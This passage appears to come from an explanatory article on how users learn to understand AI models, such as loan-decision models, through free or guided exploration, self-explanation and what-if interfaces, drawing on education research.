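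Using an agent is also a poor measure of understanding it. The guided groups had practised giving the agent orders on a schedule, and may have continued out of habit. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who practise freely might learn more about designing train networks, while those with guidance learn to use the agent, but the researchers didn't test either group's knowledge.

### What education research suggests

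In discovery learning, people work out a rule by exploring instead of being told it. A student who tries sets of numbers in Wason's task does this without guidance, as does someone who probes a loan model with no instructions. In guided discovery, the learner still explores, but a teacher suggests what to try, points out a result or asks for an explanation.

Wu and colleagues cite research supporting both self-directed exploration and guidance. People who direct their own learning may prepare better for new information and keep better track of what they know. Guidance, which educators call scaffolding, can help beginners do things they cannot yet do alone, but learners may come to depend on the prompts and fail to develop their own strategy. A sensible compromise would be for a what-if screen to suggest the first few probes and then stop, although none of the AI experiments described here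 tested that.

Asking learners to explain has more direct support. Meyers and colleagues cite studies in which people learned more by explaining a topic than by reading the material twice. In another study they cite, people who explained why items belonged to a category were more likely to discover the subtle rule behind it than people who described the items carefully. By analogy, a user who has to explain why the model approved one applicant and refused another may notice more than one who only records the results. But explaining can strengthen a wrong idea if she never tests it, so she would still need to try a case that could prove her wrong.

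Learners may not appreciate the extra effort. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, although tests showed they had learned more from demanding, active lessons. Users asked which of two AI interfaces taught them more could make the same mistake.

Unlike a teacher, the designer of a what-if screen may not know the rule users are trying to find. Software can search for an informative pair of changes to show users of a small model for loan decisions, but for a language model it may not be clear which comparison would correct a user's mistake.
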